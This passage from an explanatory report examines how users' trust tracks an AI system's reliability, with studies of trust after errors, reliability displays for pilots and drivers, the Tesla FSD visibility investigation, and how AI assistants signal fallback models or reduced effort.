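An ideal user of the running example would know that there are two states, that the system is degraded 10% of the time, and that the state will last for a while. After two wrong answers, the odds of the degraded state rise from 1:9 to 16:9, so the next answer has about an 85% chance of being right. After the right answer, that chance rises only to 86%. By comparison, the person in the table overreacts to the second error and then forgets it almost immediately.

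A real user's overreaction is partly excusable, because they don't know that the system's accuracy never falls below 80%. Whether the degraded state lasts also matters. If each request enters it independently of the one before, an error doesn't change the chance that the next answer is right, which stays at 93.5%.

### The effect of a few confidently wrong answers

After an AI system goes through a bad spell, users' trust can stay low even once the system is working normally again. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues measured this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Each of 297 people saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a stated confidence from a simulated AI. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and immediately learned the result. The questions were made-up trivia and maths that nobody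 could look up, so participants could judge each answer only by its stated confidence.

The control group used an AI that was right about 70% of the time and gave informative confidence levels, from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. Another group used the same AI, except that on questions 11 to 15 it was always wrong and at least 70% confident. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89%.

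Bets didn't recover by the end of the game. When groups saw different numbers of bad answers, the group that saw five was still betting 5.3 cents after question 40, while the control group bet 6.8. By then the five-answer group could tell right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the control group (90% against 92%), so they had learned to read the AI's confidence again but bet less on their judgment. A single bad answer had no clear effect, and seven or nine did not lower bets further than five did.

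When only the maths answers or only the trivia answers went wrong, people also bet less on the other kind of question, though the drop was larger for the kind that had failed. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was only partly specific. Someone whose assistant makes mistakes in long conversations may start to distrust its short answers too.

Correct answers given with low confidence damaged trust less. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that the expected calibration error was practically the same in every group, so a provider that monitors only that figure would miss the event that made its users lose trust.

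The game lasted about seven minutes, and the effect might weaken after a night's sleep. The result also shows that degraded states cause harm that accuracy figures don't measure. If the insurer's assistant gives a few confidently wrong answers on Monday, staff may spend the rest of the week redoing work that was right.

### Learning to discount an AI's stated confidence

Li and Steyvers tested whether people can correct for an AI that is consistently too sure or not sure enough. Each of 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI thought was most common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and got the answer at once, 50 times in a row. In fact there were equal numbers of dots of each colour, so only the confidence figure could help. The AI was right half the time for everyone, but its confidence meant different things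 in the four groups:

| AI's confidence | How to read it | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Usually right above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Usually right above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Usually right above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Usually right below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well. The reversed scale was much harder, and 44% of that group failed to learn it, meaning they correctly judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers. Fewer than 15% failed in the other groups. Those who failed with the reversed scale mostly ended up ignoring the confidence figure rather than reading it backwards.

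Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model in which the accuracy a person perceives, $v$, depends on the stated confidence, $c$:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The *baseline trust* $b$ raises or lowers perceived accuracy at every level of confidence, and the *sensitivity* $w$ sets how much weight the person gives to the confidence figure. This is the same form as the recalibration curve that an operator can fit to marked answers, except that here the curve is in the user's head. After every answer, right or wrong, the person adjusts both values in proportion to how surprised they were:

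$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha\,(g - v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(g - v)\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Again, $g$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, participants began with $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$, so they expected an AI with 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time. For illustration, suppose the AI gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence, and the learning rate is 0.05 for both values.

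- The log-odds of 95% are 2.944, so the right-hand side of the formula is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.944 = 2.63, and perceived accuracy is 93.3%.
- The answer is wrong, so the surprise is 0 − 0.933 = −0.933.
- Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.933 = 0.553.
- Sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.933 × 2.944 = 0.553.
- The next time the AI says 95%, perceived accuracy is 89.8%.

A right answer would have raised perceived accuracy only from 93.3% to 93.5%. Undoing the one error takes about a dozen right answers in a row, even though the learning rate is the same for right answers and errors. Failures count for more in this model only because a user who expects success finds them more surprising.

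The learning rates that Li and Steyvers estimated were mostly higher than 0.05 and differed by outcome. With the overconfident AI, people adjusted baseline trust at a rate of 0.46 when it was wrong and 0.29 when it was right. With the underconfident AI, the rate was higher when the AI was right, so people seem to learn most from whichever outcome reveals the AI's bias.

Learning was easier in the experiment than it usually is. An ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly from the confidence figure, far more than the confidence of real language models usually allows. The figure also meant the same thing in all 50 trials, whereas its meaning changes when a system keeps reporting 95% confidence in a degraded state.

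### A chatbot with injected faults

The tasks described so far are much simpler than most work with an AI assistant. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) used more realistic tasks in *CRiDiT*. Fifteen people worked with a chatbot, five each on hiring, financial and legal tasks, over 144 recorded steps. A hidden researcher sometimes altered the prompts to introduce a flaw or to have one corrected. The software kept one score for how trustworthy the system was and another for how much the participant trusted it.

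The researcher lowered the quality of the system's answers 25 times. The participant's trust score did not change in 16 of those cases, and it rose in some of the other nine. When the trust score was too high relative to the system's score, the screen showed a fixed warning: "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." When this warning was the only intervention, the trust score stayed the same on 21 of 26 such steps.

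These figures are weak evidence that people miss many faults in realistic work and take little notice of a general warning. The study had only fifteen participants. The hidden researcher chose when to step in and how serious each fault was, so there is no independent measure of whether the faults were noticeable. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the formulas for both scores by judgment and did not validate them.

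The trust score depended mainly on whether the participant accepted or rejected each answer, so it might hardly change if someone became a little more wary but kept accepting answers. The score stayed the same in 66 of the 93 steps where the researcher did not add a correction or explanation, so it was hardly more likely to change after a fault than at other times. The warnings are also questionable because the system's score dropped before the participant had seen the faulty answer. The software could therefore report over-trust in someone who had not yet had a chance to react.

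### Why people adapt in some experiments and not in others

The experiments where people adapted well gave them the right answer immediately and kept the pattern stable long enough to learn.

| Study | Right answer shown each time | How reliability changed | Did trust or estimates follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Steyvers | Yes | It didn't; confidence had a fixed meaning | Yes, except for many with the reversed scale |
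| Yu and colleagues | Yes | Between monitors that people knew were different | Yes, after 20 to 26 trials |
| Strickland and colleagues | Yes | Without warning | Partly, and late |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | In steps of 10 points | No |
| Rittenberg and colleagues | No | In steps of 10 points | Only if the aid started at 70% or more |
| Ding and colleagues | No | Hidden faults in single answers | Rarely |

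Holland and Neyedli's results are harder to explain, because their participants had immediate feedback and 50 trials at each level. These participants may have had less need to study the aid because they could see the squares and form their own view. In the glass factory and the dot task, people had only the aid to rely on. How researchers measure trust also matters, because asking people to estimate the chance that the next answer is correct may reveal changes that a general trust rating misses. Feedback therefore helps people learn how reliable an aid is but does not ensure that they will.

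Users of AI assistants often get no feedback on the answers and can't count on reliability staying the same. A claims handler may find out that an answer was wrong only when a customer complains a month later, and may never find out about most errors. At the slow learning rate of 0.03, a user who immediately learns whether each answer was right needs about 23 answers to move their estimate of reliability halfway from 95% to 80%. A user who learns this for only one answer in five needs about 115.

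Degraded states may not last long enough for trust to adjust. The word limit that made Claude Code worse in April 2026 was in force for four days. Someone who sends 20 requests a week would get about 11 answers in that time, and even with perfect feedback, their estimate of its reliability would have moved little more than a quarter of the way to the new level. When degraded requests are scattered among normal ones, there is no new level for trust to settle at, and users can learn only the overall average from experience.

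### Repairing trust after a failure

A user's trust should fall while a system is degraded and recover once it works normally again, but good performance only sometimes restores it. In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, people worked with an industrial robot whose eyes or arrows signalled its next movement. Trust rose during a block without errors, fell after a misleading signal and recovered in another block without errors. But in the game of Dhuliawala and colleagues, 45 normal questions did not restore users' bets, and a perfect aid did not restore the trust of people who had started with one that was right half the time. Recovery seems easier after a single error than after a run of errors or a bad start, though the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison.

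Systems can also try to repair trust by correcting or explaining their mistakes. In the chatbot experiment, Ding and colleagues found that trust rose after five of nine corrections and fell after three. They suggest that a correction can lower trust by revealing a flaw the user had missed. If so, the lower trust may be deserved, and an operator shouldn't count it as a failure of the correction.

Explanations that added information without making the answer more correct raised trust in seven of ten cases. They did so in three of the four cases where the software had already classified trust as too high. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that using explanations to repair trust is risky, because trust may recover while the system is still degraded. An operator would do better to fix the fault before using explanations to rebuild trust.

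A clear signal that the system has changed might spare people from relearning its reliability one answer at a time. In the glass factory, trust in the perfect monitor reached the top of the scale, but trust in each imperfect monitor started at about 0.6 on average. People knew that each monitor was new and seem to have partly reset their trust. The monitors came in random order, which makes it hard to tell how much each person did this, and a new monitor is not quite the same as a repaired one.

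## Experiments with displays of current reliability

A *reliability display* shows users how reliable a system currently is, which they would otherwise have to work out from its right and wrong answers. In most experiments with pilots and drivers, people with such a display did better when the automation was performing poorly. The results are less encouraging for people who had no better way to do the task themselves.

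### Pilots and an icing aid

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, but the two kinds of stall need roughly opposite recoveries, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the situation worse. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an automated aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator.

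Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, like the user in the running example who knows the 93.5% figure but can't see the state. The other half had a display of the aid's current confidence and its recent trend. The pilots with the display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

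The reversals suggest that the display helped by showing pilots when the aid's confidence was low, which gave them a reason to doubt its diagnosis and try another recovery they knew. Each group had only 15 pilots, but they were experienced professionals doing a realistic task, which is rare in this research. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 publications and found that only a few had recruited experts and none had tested a display or any other remedy in the field.

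### Automated cars that show their uncertainty

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs*, put 59 drivers in a simulated automated car in snow. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car could drive itself. These drivers took control faster than the control group when they needed to, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

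Although the drivers had less trust, they could still look away more because they expected the display to alert them when they needed to look back. Their safety therefore depended on the display being right, and the experiment did not test what would happen if the display failed to register the snow.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a simpler display, a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. Drivers who had the symbol kept a larger margin before a collision when the automation failed, and they better understood that it could fail. But they also trusted the car more than drivers without the symbol, the reverse of Helldin and colleagues' result. Showing uncertainty may lower trust by revealing the automation's limits, or raise it because drivers appreciate the warning, so a designer can't judge a reliability display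 by whether average trust went up or down.

A display also takes attention. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, showed drivers uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number. Drivers took over more safely and adjusted where they looked based on the level of uncertainty. However, their workload rose and they did worse on the visual search task they were given to do while the car drove.

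Researchers commonly count trust as calibrated when people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this is only a relative measure. Suppose users in the running example trust the system at 94% in the normal state and 90% in the degraded state. The display would succeed by this measure because trust is lower in the degraded state, but users would still overestimate the system's reliability in that state by ten percentage points.

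### When reliance changes but results do not

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied an aid that helps soldiers tell friends from enemies. It can recognise a friendly soldier's equipment, but otherwise it can report only "unknown", which might mean an enemy or a friend whose equipment isn't responding. Twenty-four people did a simulated shooting task without the aid, with a 67% reliable version and with an 80% reliable one. Half of them knew these figures, and they matched their readiness to shoot to the aid's reliability better than those who had to work it out for themselves.

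*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment in which 72 online participants predicted from census details whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each case, some participants saw how confident an AI model was in its own prediction. They followed the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, as a designer would want, but the confidence score did not make the final decisions more accurate.

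Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that people also need knowledge the model lacks. If a case that is hard for the model is just as hard for the person, rejecting the model's answer only replaces one doubtful guess with another.

The running example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a display tells the insurer's claims handlers exactly when their assistant is in its degraded state, and they then ignore its answers and rely on their own memory of the policies. If they are right 75% of the time, overall accuracy is

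$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.930,$$

which is slightly worse than the 93.5% they would get by accepting every answer. If they look up the policy instead and are right 98% of the time, accuracy rises to 95.3%. The display is the same in both cases. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots were more like the handlers who look things up, since they had another recovery to try and could see whether it worked.

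### Explaining an AI's limits beforehand

It takes less effort to explain a system's weaknesses once, before people start using it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK and an AI model that classifies images of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles. Each participant judged 15 of the model's predictions. Everyone saw a melanoma score, a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the model, and a reliability score based on how familiar the image was to the model. The two scores sometimes conflicted. For example, one lesion scored 98 out of 100 for melanoma but only 11 for reliability.

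The five groups differed only in their introduction. One saw no examples, one saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident predictions, and one saw both. The fifth group also saw both, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could change the prediction a great deal.

The explanation of limits had a small and inconsistent effect. Compared with the group that saw no examples, it changed the gap between people's trust in individual predictions and the model's performance on three of six performance measures, and the gap between their accuracy estimates and its performance on four of six. It made no reliable difference to scores on a general trust questionnaire, and it didn't matter whether people had seen confident or unconfident examples. Participants may not have distinguished trust from accuracy, since their ratings of the two were almost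 interchangeable.

Trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which may be because participants never learned the correct diagnoses. They had to judge the model from its scores, the image and a short lesson on the signs of skin cancer.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each person received one of five sets of cases. The choice of set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust was, and the introduction explained about 3%. But much of that 31% could arise even if nobody noticed how good the model was. If everyone rated their trust at 70%, people whose set contained 70% correct predictions would be perfectly calibrated, and people whose set contained 50% would be off by 20 points. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

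The experiment also can't show whether the reliability score helped, because every group had it. No one had to decide what to do about a lesion, so the effect on reliance and decision quality is unknown.

Information given beforehand has worked better in driving. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Khastgir and others in which people learned what an automated vehicle could and couldn't do before they used it. The information increased their trust in the less capable vehicle, yet they had fewer accidents in it.

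### How to show a drop in reliability

The experiments on pilots and drivers showed current reliability as a trend, a level, a symbol, or a number combined with a heartbeat. Each format worked better than showing nothing or only the overall figure, but none of these studies compared the formats with each other. A trend is arguably useful where reliability declines gradually, as it might when a conversation grows very long. It adds little when a weaker model suddenly takes over, and a symbol or short label would do.

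People who see a label such as "reduced reliability" have to guess how large the reduction is, but an accurate number spares them the guess. An operator who has measured the assistant as 80% reliable in its degraded state can show that figure. If the operator knows only that a fallback model has taken over, the label is better than an invented number.

Designers also have to decide whether a display should give advice. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder compared two icing aids. A *status display* tells pilots what is wrong, such as ice on the tail, and a *command display* tells them what to do about it. Nine pilots had the status display, nine had the command display and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches.

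Both the status display and the command display helped pilots when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid at all, especially if they had the command display or the icing was of an unfamiliar kind. Sarter and Schroeder therefore recommend considering status displays wherever an aid is not perfectly reliable. Their displays described the ice, not the aid's reliability, but the same reasoning probably applies. For example, a claims handler who is told "The assistant has not read the full policy", rather than "do not use this answer", can notice that the question doesn't depend on the policy and decide for themselves whether to use the answer.

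In *Adaptive Trust Calibration for Human-AI Collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested a cue that appears when the user seems to be relying on the system too much, rather than a display that is always on or appears only when something changes. In their online simulation, 116 people inspected roads for potholes with a drone, either by hand or with automatic inspection that became less reliable in some weather. Software tracked which method they chose and gave a simple cue when they appeared to over-trust the automation. The cues helped them adjust their reliance on it. Marusich and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such prompts can overcome the inertia in people's trust.

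This result is more promising than that of Ding and colleagues' chatbot experiment, in which fixed warnings usually left the trust score unchanged. The drone's users may have found it easier to respond because they could switch to manual inspection immediately, whereas a warning to "verify the output carefully" doesn't tell people how. However, cues based on behaviour appear only after someone has begun to rely on the system too much, which may be too late for a driver.

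None of these experiments isolates the effect of telling people why reliability dropped. Knowing the cause can help people judge whether a warning matters to them. For example, a driver who reads "camera blocked by glare" can check where the sun is. However, Wischnewski and colleagues cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people who could see more of a model's workings became worse at catching its mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

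### False alarms

The software behind a reliability display sometimes has to infer that the system is degraded, and it will make mistakes. Suppose that it catches 80% of the degraded requests in the running example but also flags 10% of the normal ones. Out of 1,000 requests:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal requests | 90 | 810 | 900 |
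| All requests | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |
| Answers that are right | 88% | 95% | 93.5% |

Only 80 of the 170 flags are correct, or 47%. The software is right about most requests of each kind, but normal requests are nine times as common, so a small share of them produces more flags than a large share of the degraded ones. In general, if a share $p$ of requests is degraded and the software flags a share $h$ of those and a share $f$ of the normal ones, the share of flags that are correct is

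$$\frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}.$$

A larger share of flags are wrong when the degraded state is rarer. If only 1% of requests were degraded, about 7% of the same software's flags would be correct.

A flag that is wrong more often than not can still be useful. If an answer's chance of being right depends only on the state and not on the flag, as assumed in the last row of the table, a user who checks the 170 flagged answers will see about 20 of the 65 wrong ones, compared with only 11 if they check 170 answers at random. The user in the first section's example, who checks anything with less than a 90% chance of being right, should check every flagged answer.

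People who see a warning and check the answer find nothing wrong 88% of the time. Parasuraman and Riley's account of ignored alarms suggests that many will stop checking. A display that says "80% reliable" beside each flag would be wrong because it ignores the false alarms; the correct figure is 88%.

The operator can set the software to raise fewer flags. If it flagged 1% of normal requests and 50% of degraded ones, 85% of its flags would be correct, but out of every 1,000 requests it would miss 50 degraded ones instead of 20. The better setting depends on how much harm a missed warning can do, which in a car can include a death.

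Some conditions don't require this trade-off. Software that sets an assistant's effort level or switches it to a fallback model can report this from its own records. False alarms are a problem mainly for conditions the system has to detect, such as a hidden server fault or a camera with an obscured view.

### Tesla's driver assistance in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes a car while the driver supervises. It uses only cameras to monitor the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when camera visibility had become too poor and warn the driver. One of the warnings reads "FSD Degraded". These warnings display the system's current reliability in everyday driving, which has consequences that a simulator can't reproduce.

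The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating whether the software works since October 2024, when it opened a preliminary evaluation after four reported crashes. It is concerned about conditions the car can't clear for itself, such as glare, fog and airborne dust. Wipers and headlights can deal with ordinary rain and darkness.

By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until just before the crash. Tesla's records showed further crashes of this kind, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

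A late warning may be little better than none. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 29 metres a second, so a warning two seconds before it reaches a stopped vehicle leaves 58 metres. Hard braking on a dry road takes up most of that distance, even if the driver reacts instantly. Drivers who look away because they expect a warning, like those in Helldin and colleagues' experiment, will take longer to react.

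Tesla started work on an improved version of the software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned that even the updated software fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers properly, and is examining six more recent incidents. It also believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led the company to report too few crashes.

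These findings can't show how often the software fails. If it detects fog and the driver takes over in time, there is no crash for NHTSA to investigate, so a collection of crashes will consist mostly of failures however good the software is. The nine crashes do show that the warning can fail in conditions drivers regularly encounter. Estimating how often it fails would require knowing how many times FSD was used in such conditions and how many of those times it gave a warning.

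In a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla for counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses for two versions of its software. It also asked how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility, and how much longer it takes to alert the driver. NHTSA also asked about changes Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false alarms, which can make a car brake for no reason, and whether those changes caused the software to miss more real cases.

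In 2024 Tesla also made its "FSD Degraded" alert less conspicuous by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why, and whether it studied the effect on drivers' ability to respond. False alerts are less annoying without a chime, but a driver looking out of the side window can't see the message and could have heard the chime.

Tesla may also have led drivers to expect too much of FSD. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had become too difficult for FSD, or that they had to step in. It lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Someone who believes that has little reason to take over when visibility gets worse, and may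 not take a yellow warning seriously.

The investigation is now an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. This stage typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Tesla's answers about the alert's colour and the counts of false alarms were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those about how it designed its alerts and what it did to reduce false alarms. NHTSA does not appear to have ordered a recall or closed the case since then.

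## Telling users of AI assistants that quality is reduced

An AI assistant's software usually records a drop in effort or a switch to a fallback model, whereas a car has to detect a condition such as glare. Designers still have to decide when to notify users, where to put the notice, how to word it and what to let users do next. They also have to plan for users who paste the answer into a letter without the notice.

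### What should trigger a notice

It makes more sense to notify users when a drop in quality would change what they do than to announce every change in operating conditions. Someone who checks any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right would start checking if that chance fell from 95% to 80%, but not if it fell to 93%. Many changes hardly matter, and a notice that an assistant had dropped from maximum effort to the level below, for instance, could send people to check answers that were as good as usual.

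Only the operator can apply this rule, because the same fallback can reduce quality a little on one kind of task and a lot on another. The provider can report every change of model or effort to the operator's software, and the operator can decide which changes staff need to see. People who use a chatbot at home have no operator, so a small label on each answer is probably the best compromise for them.

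The notice should stay visible for as long as quality is reduced. Suppose a safety filter moves a conversation in one of Claude's apps to a weaker model on the fifth of the user's 30 messages. If the user doesn't switch back, the weaker model writes 26 answers, and a notice shown only at the moment of the switch accompanies just the first.

### Where users see it

A label on the answer works even when degraded requests are scattered among normal ones. A banner across the session suits a lasting state, such as a usage limit that resets at three o'clock. A status page, where a company reports outages, suits a fault that affects many customers, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer was affected. Early in Anthropic's misrouting fault of August 2025, users could have learned from such a page that about one Claude Sonnet 4 request in 125 was going to the wrong servers, but not whether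 their own was among them.

Claude's apps show a notice and a label when they switch a conversation from Fable 5 to a fallback model. The model menu also stays on the fallback, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic does the same for fallbacks from Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

OpenAI has moved towards showing users more about how ChatGPT is running. When users complained about GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in a post reproduced by Dataconomy (2025) to change the interface "to indicate which model is working". ChatGPT now offers Plus and Pro subscribers named effort levels, from Instant to Extra High. OpenAI warns that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" does not change the level on those plans. A user who types those words may believe they have raised the effort, and can learn otherwise only from the label.

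Users can miss a difference between models even when the label is accurate. In August 2026, OpenAI tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the new version runs only in Chat. Codex, the company's coding agent, and Work, its tool for longer office tasks, kept the earlier version, so two answers marked "GPT-5.6 Sol" could come from different models. In an October 2026 release note, OpenAI told some subscribers that a default preset in Work might show GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at Light. Someone who always picks the same preset could miss a change in both model and effort.

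Notices can also arrive after the change they describe. OpenAI began sending some GPT-5.3-Codex requests to another model for security reasons before all versions of Codex could display a notice. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a notice available only in an early test version of the command-line program, with the other versions due to get it within days. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user complained that false triggers were locking people out of the model.

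| Product | What people can see | What they may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's apps | A notice of the switch and the model's name on the answer | How much worse the fallback is at their task |
| Claude's programming interface | The model that answered and a record of each attempt | Anything the developer chooses not to display |
| ChatGPT | The chosen effort level | Whether a familiar model name now covers a different version |
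| Codex | A message when OpenAI reroutes a request | Past rerouting, from before the message existed |
| OpenAI's programming interface | A named error when OpenAI withdraws access for suspicious security work | Which request raised suspicion, if the decision rests on a pattern |

### A poor notice and a good one

Suppose that the insurer in the running example has reached a usage limit, and a fallback model will answer its claims handlers until three o'clock. The assistant could display this:

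> AI can make mistakes. Performance may be reduced at busy times. Please verify important information.

The sentences are true all day, so a handler can't use them to tell whether performance is reduced at a given hour or by how much. The instruction to "verify" doesn't specify what to look up, so the handler has to decide. The sentences resemble the fixed warning that rarely changed the trust score in Ding and colleagues' chatbot experiment.

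A better notice appears only while the fallback model is answering:

> The backup model wrote this answer. It gets about 80 in 100 of our policy questions right, compared with 95 for the usual model. Check the clause in the policy before you tell the customer. The usual model should be back at 3 pm.

The notice would appear on the answer itself, with one button that opens the policy and another that saves the question for three o'clock. The handler would then know how much quality has dropped, what to do about it and when the drop will end. The provider couldn't write this notice alone, because it doesn't know how the fallback performs on the insurer's policies or what the handler should look up, and the operator could write it only after learning from the provider that the model had changed.

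The figure of 80 in 100 is an average across policy questions, so an answer about an unusual policy may well be less likely to be right. If the insurer hasn't tested the fallback, it should tell users, "We haven't measured how it does on policy questions."

Words such as "weaker" are unclear unless the reader knows what the comparison is with. When The Decoder reported that OpenAI was restricting free users to its weakest model, OpenAI replied that the model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was better than the one those users had before. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* now includes both that reply and the point that free users no longer get any of OpenAI's leading reasoning models. Both comparisons are fair, but in a notice about reduced quality, the useful comparison is with what the user normally gets.

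### What the user can do next

A notice is more useful if it comes with a choice. In Claude's apps, users can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. They can then edit the message and retry, or choose to send it to a less capable model. Anthropic leaves switching on by default, which suits casual questions, but an insurer might prefer the pause for questions about payouts.

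Anthropic warns that after a user switches back to the better model, the filter may trigger again if the flagged message is still in the conversation. A good notice would therefore offer a "switch back" button and also suggest editing the message or starting a new conversation.

Providers also differ in what they do at a usage limit. In 2025 OpenAI told subscribers that when they reached their limit for o3, an earlier reasoning model, they would see a pop-up and could no longer select the model. OpenAI now says that at the Thinking limit, ChatGPT "may continue with another available model". Continuing avoids interrupting the user, but it makes the label on the answer much more important.

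A button for trying again at once can make matters worse when the cause is load. Recall the company with ten servers, each able to run a large model at 10 requests a second or a small one at 40. At a peak of 160 requests a second, it gives the small model two servers, and half of the answers still come from the large model. Suppose everyone who gets the small model sees a notice and immediately resends the request once. Demand rises to 240 a second, and the company has to give the small model five servers:

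$$5 \times 10 + 5 \times 40 = 250.$$

The large model now writes only 50 of every 240 answers, and accuracy falls from 87.5% to about 83%. Offering to rerun the question later would avoid this drop.

### When the answer leaves the assistant

A claims handler who copies an answer into an email usually copies the text without the reduced-quality label. Software that requests an answer and keeps only the text also loses the label.

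Anthropic's programming interface gives developers enough information to tell users when a different model has answered. Each response names the model that produced it. If a safety filter caused a fallback, the response also contains a marker with the requested model, the fallback model and the category of the refusal, and a billing record lists every attempt. Anthropic uses this fallback only for refusals. If the requested model is overloaded or the customer has hit a rate limit, the developer gets an error instead of a weaker model's answer.

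A developer who relies on the marker alone will still miss most of a long fallback. After one refusal, Anthropic may send later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, and those responses carry no marker because no model refused. The developer's program should check the billing record and the model's name for every response.

Streaming, in which text appears as the model writes it, can also cause errors in recording which model wrote an answer. If the filter stops the first model halfway through, the fallback continues from there, but the opening message will already have given the first model's name. A program that reads the name only once will attribute the whole answer to the first model.

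The model name may not show everything that changed, either. When a request using one of Claude Sonnet 5.5's thinking settings falls back to Sonnet 5, the older model runs it with thinking switched off. Anthropic's sample response has a field for the model but none for effort, so developers need to save the effort level they requested along with the answer.

According to *Fallbacks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute's testing tool Inspect records which model served each answer. Without this record, a researcher could publish a score for one model that partly belonged to another. Inspect supports these fallbacks only on Anthropic's own interface and warns users who request them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

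The insurer could similarly store the model, effort level and time with each draft letter. It could also put a line at the top of the draft, such as "Written by the backup model. Check the clause before sending.", which the handler deletes after checking. The customer doesn't need to see that line if the handler has confirmed the answer. But if the draft goes to another AI system first, perhaps for translation, the software should pass the warning on as a separate field, because the second model has no other source for that information.

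### The effort notices in Claude Code

Making a setting visible may have little effect on what users choose, as with Claude Code in spring 2026. After users complained about the lower default effort, Anthropic added startup notices and an effort selector, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword for requesting more thought. Most users still stayed on medium effort.

Some people surely ignored the notices, but others may have read them and been content with medium effort because it meant shorter waits and slower use of their allowance. Some may have kept the setting and reviewed the code more carefully, which would count as a success for the notice even though they didn't change the setting. Anthropic has published no percentages and describes no comparison group, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

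The notices were meant to tell people that they could change the default. A user might also have needed to know how much worse the medium setting would be at their task. The small loss that Anthropic had measured in its own tests would have been unlikely to persuade users to switch.

Still, an operator shouldn't rely on staff to correct a bad default. Anthropic eventually raised its default effort level to "xhigh" for Opus 4.7 and "high" for its other models. If the insurer finds that medium effort is good enough for questions about office hours but too unreliable for questions about payouts, it should set the level by type of question instead of asking forty handlers to remember to change it.

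### A reasoning test on GPT-5.6 Sol

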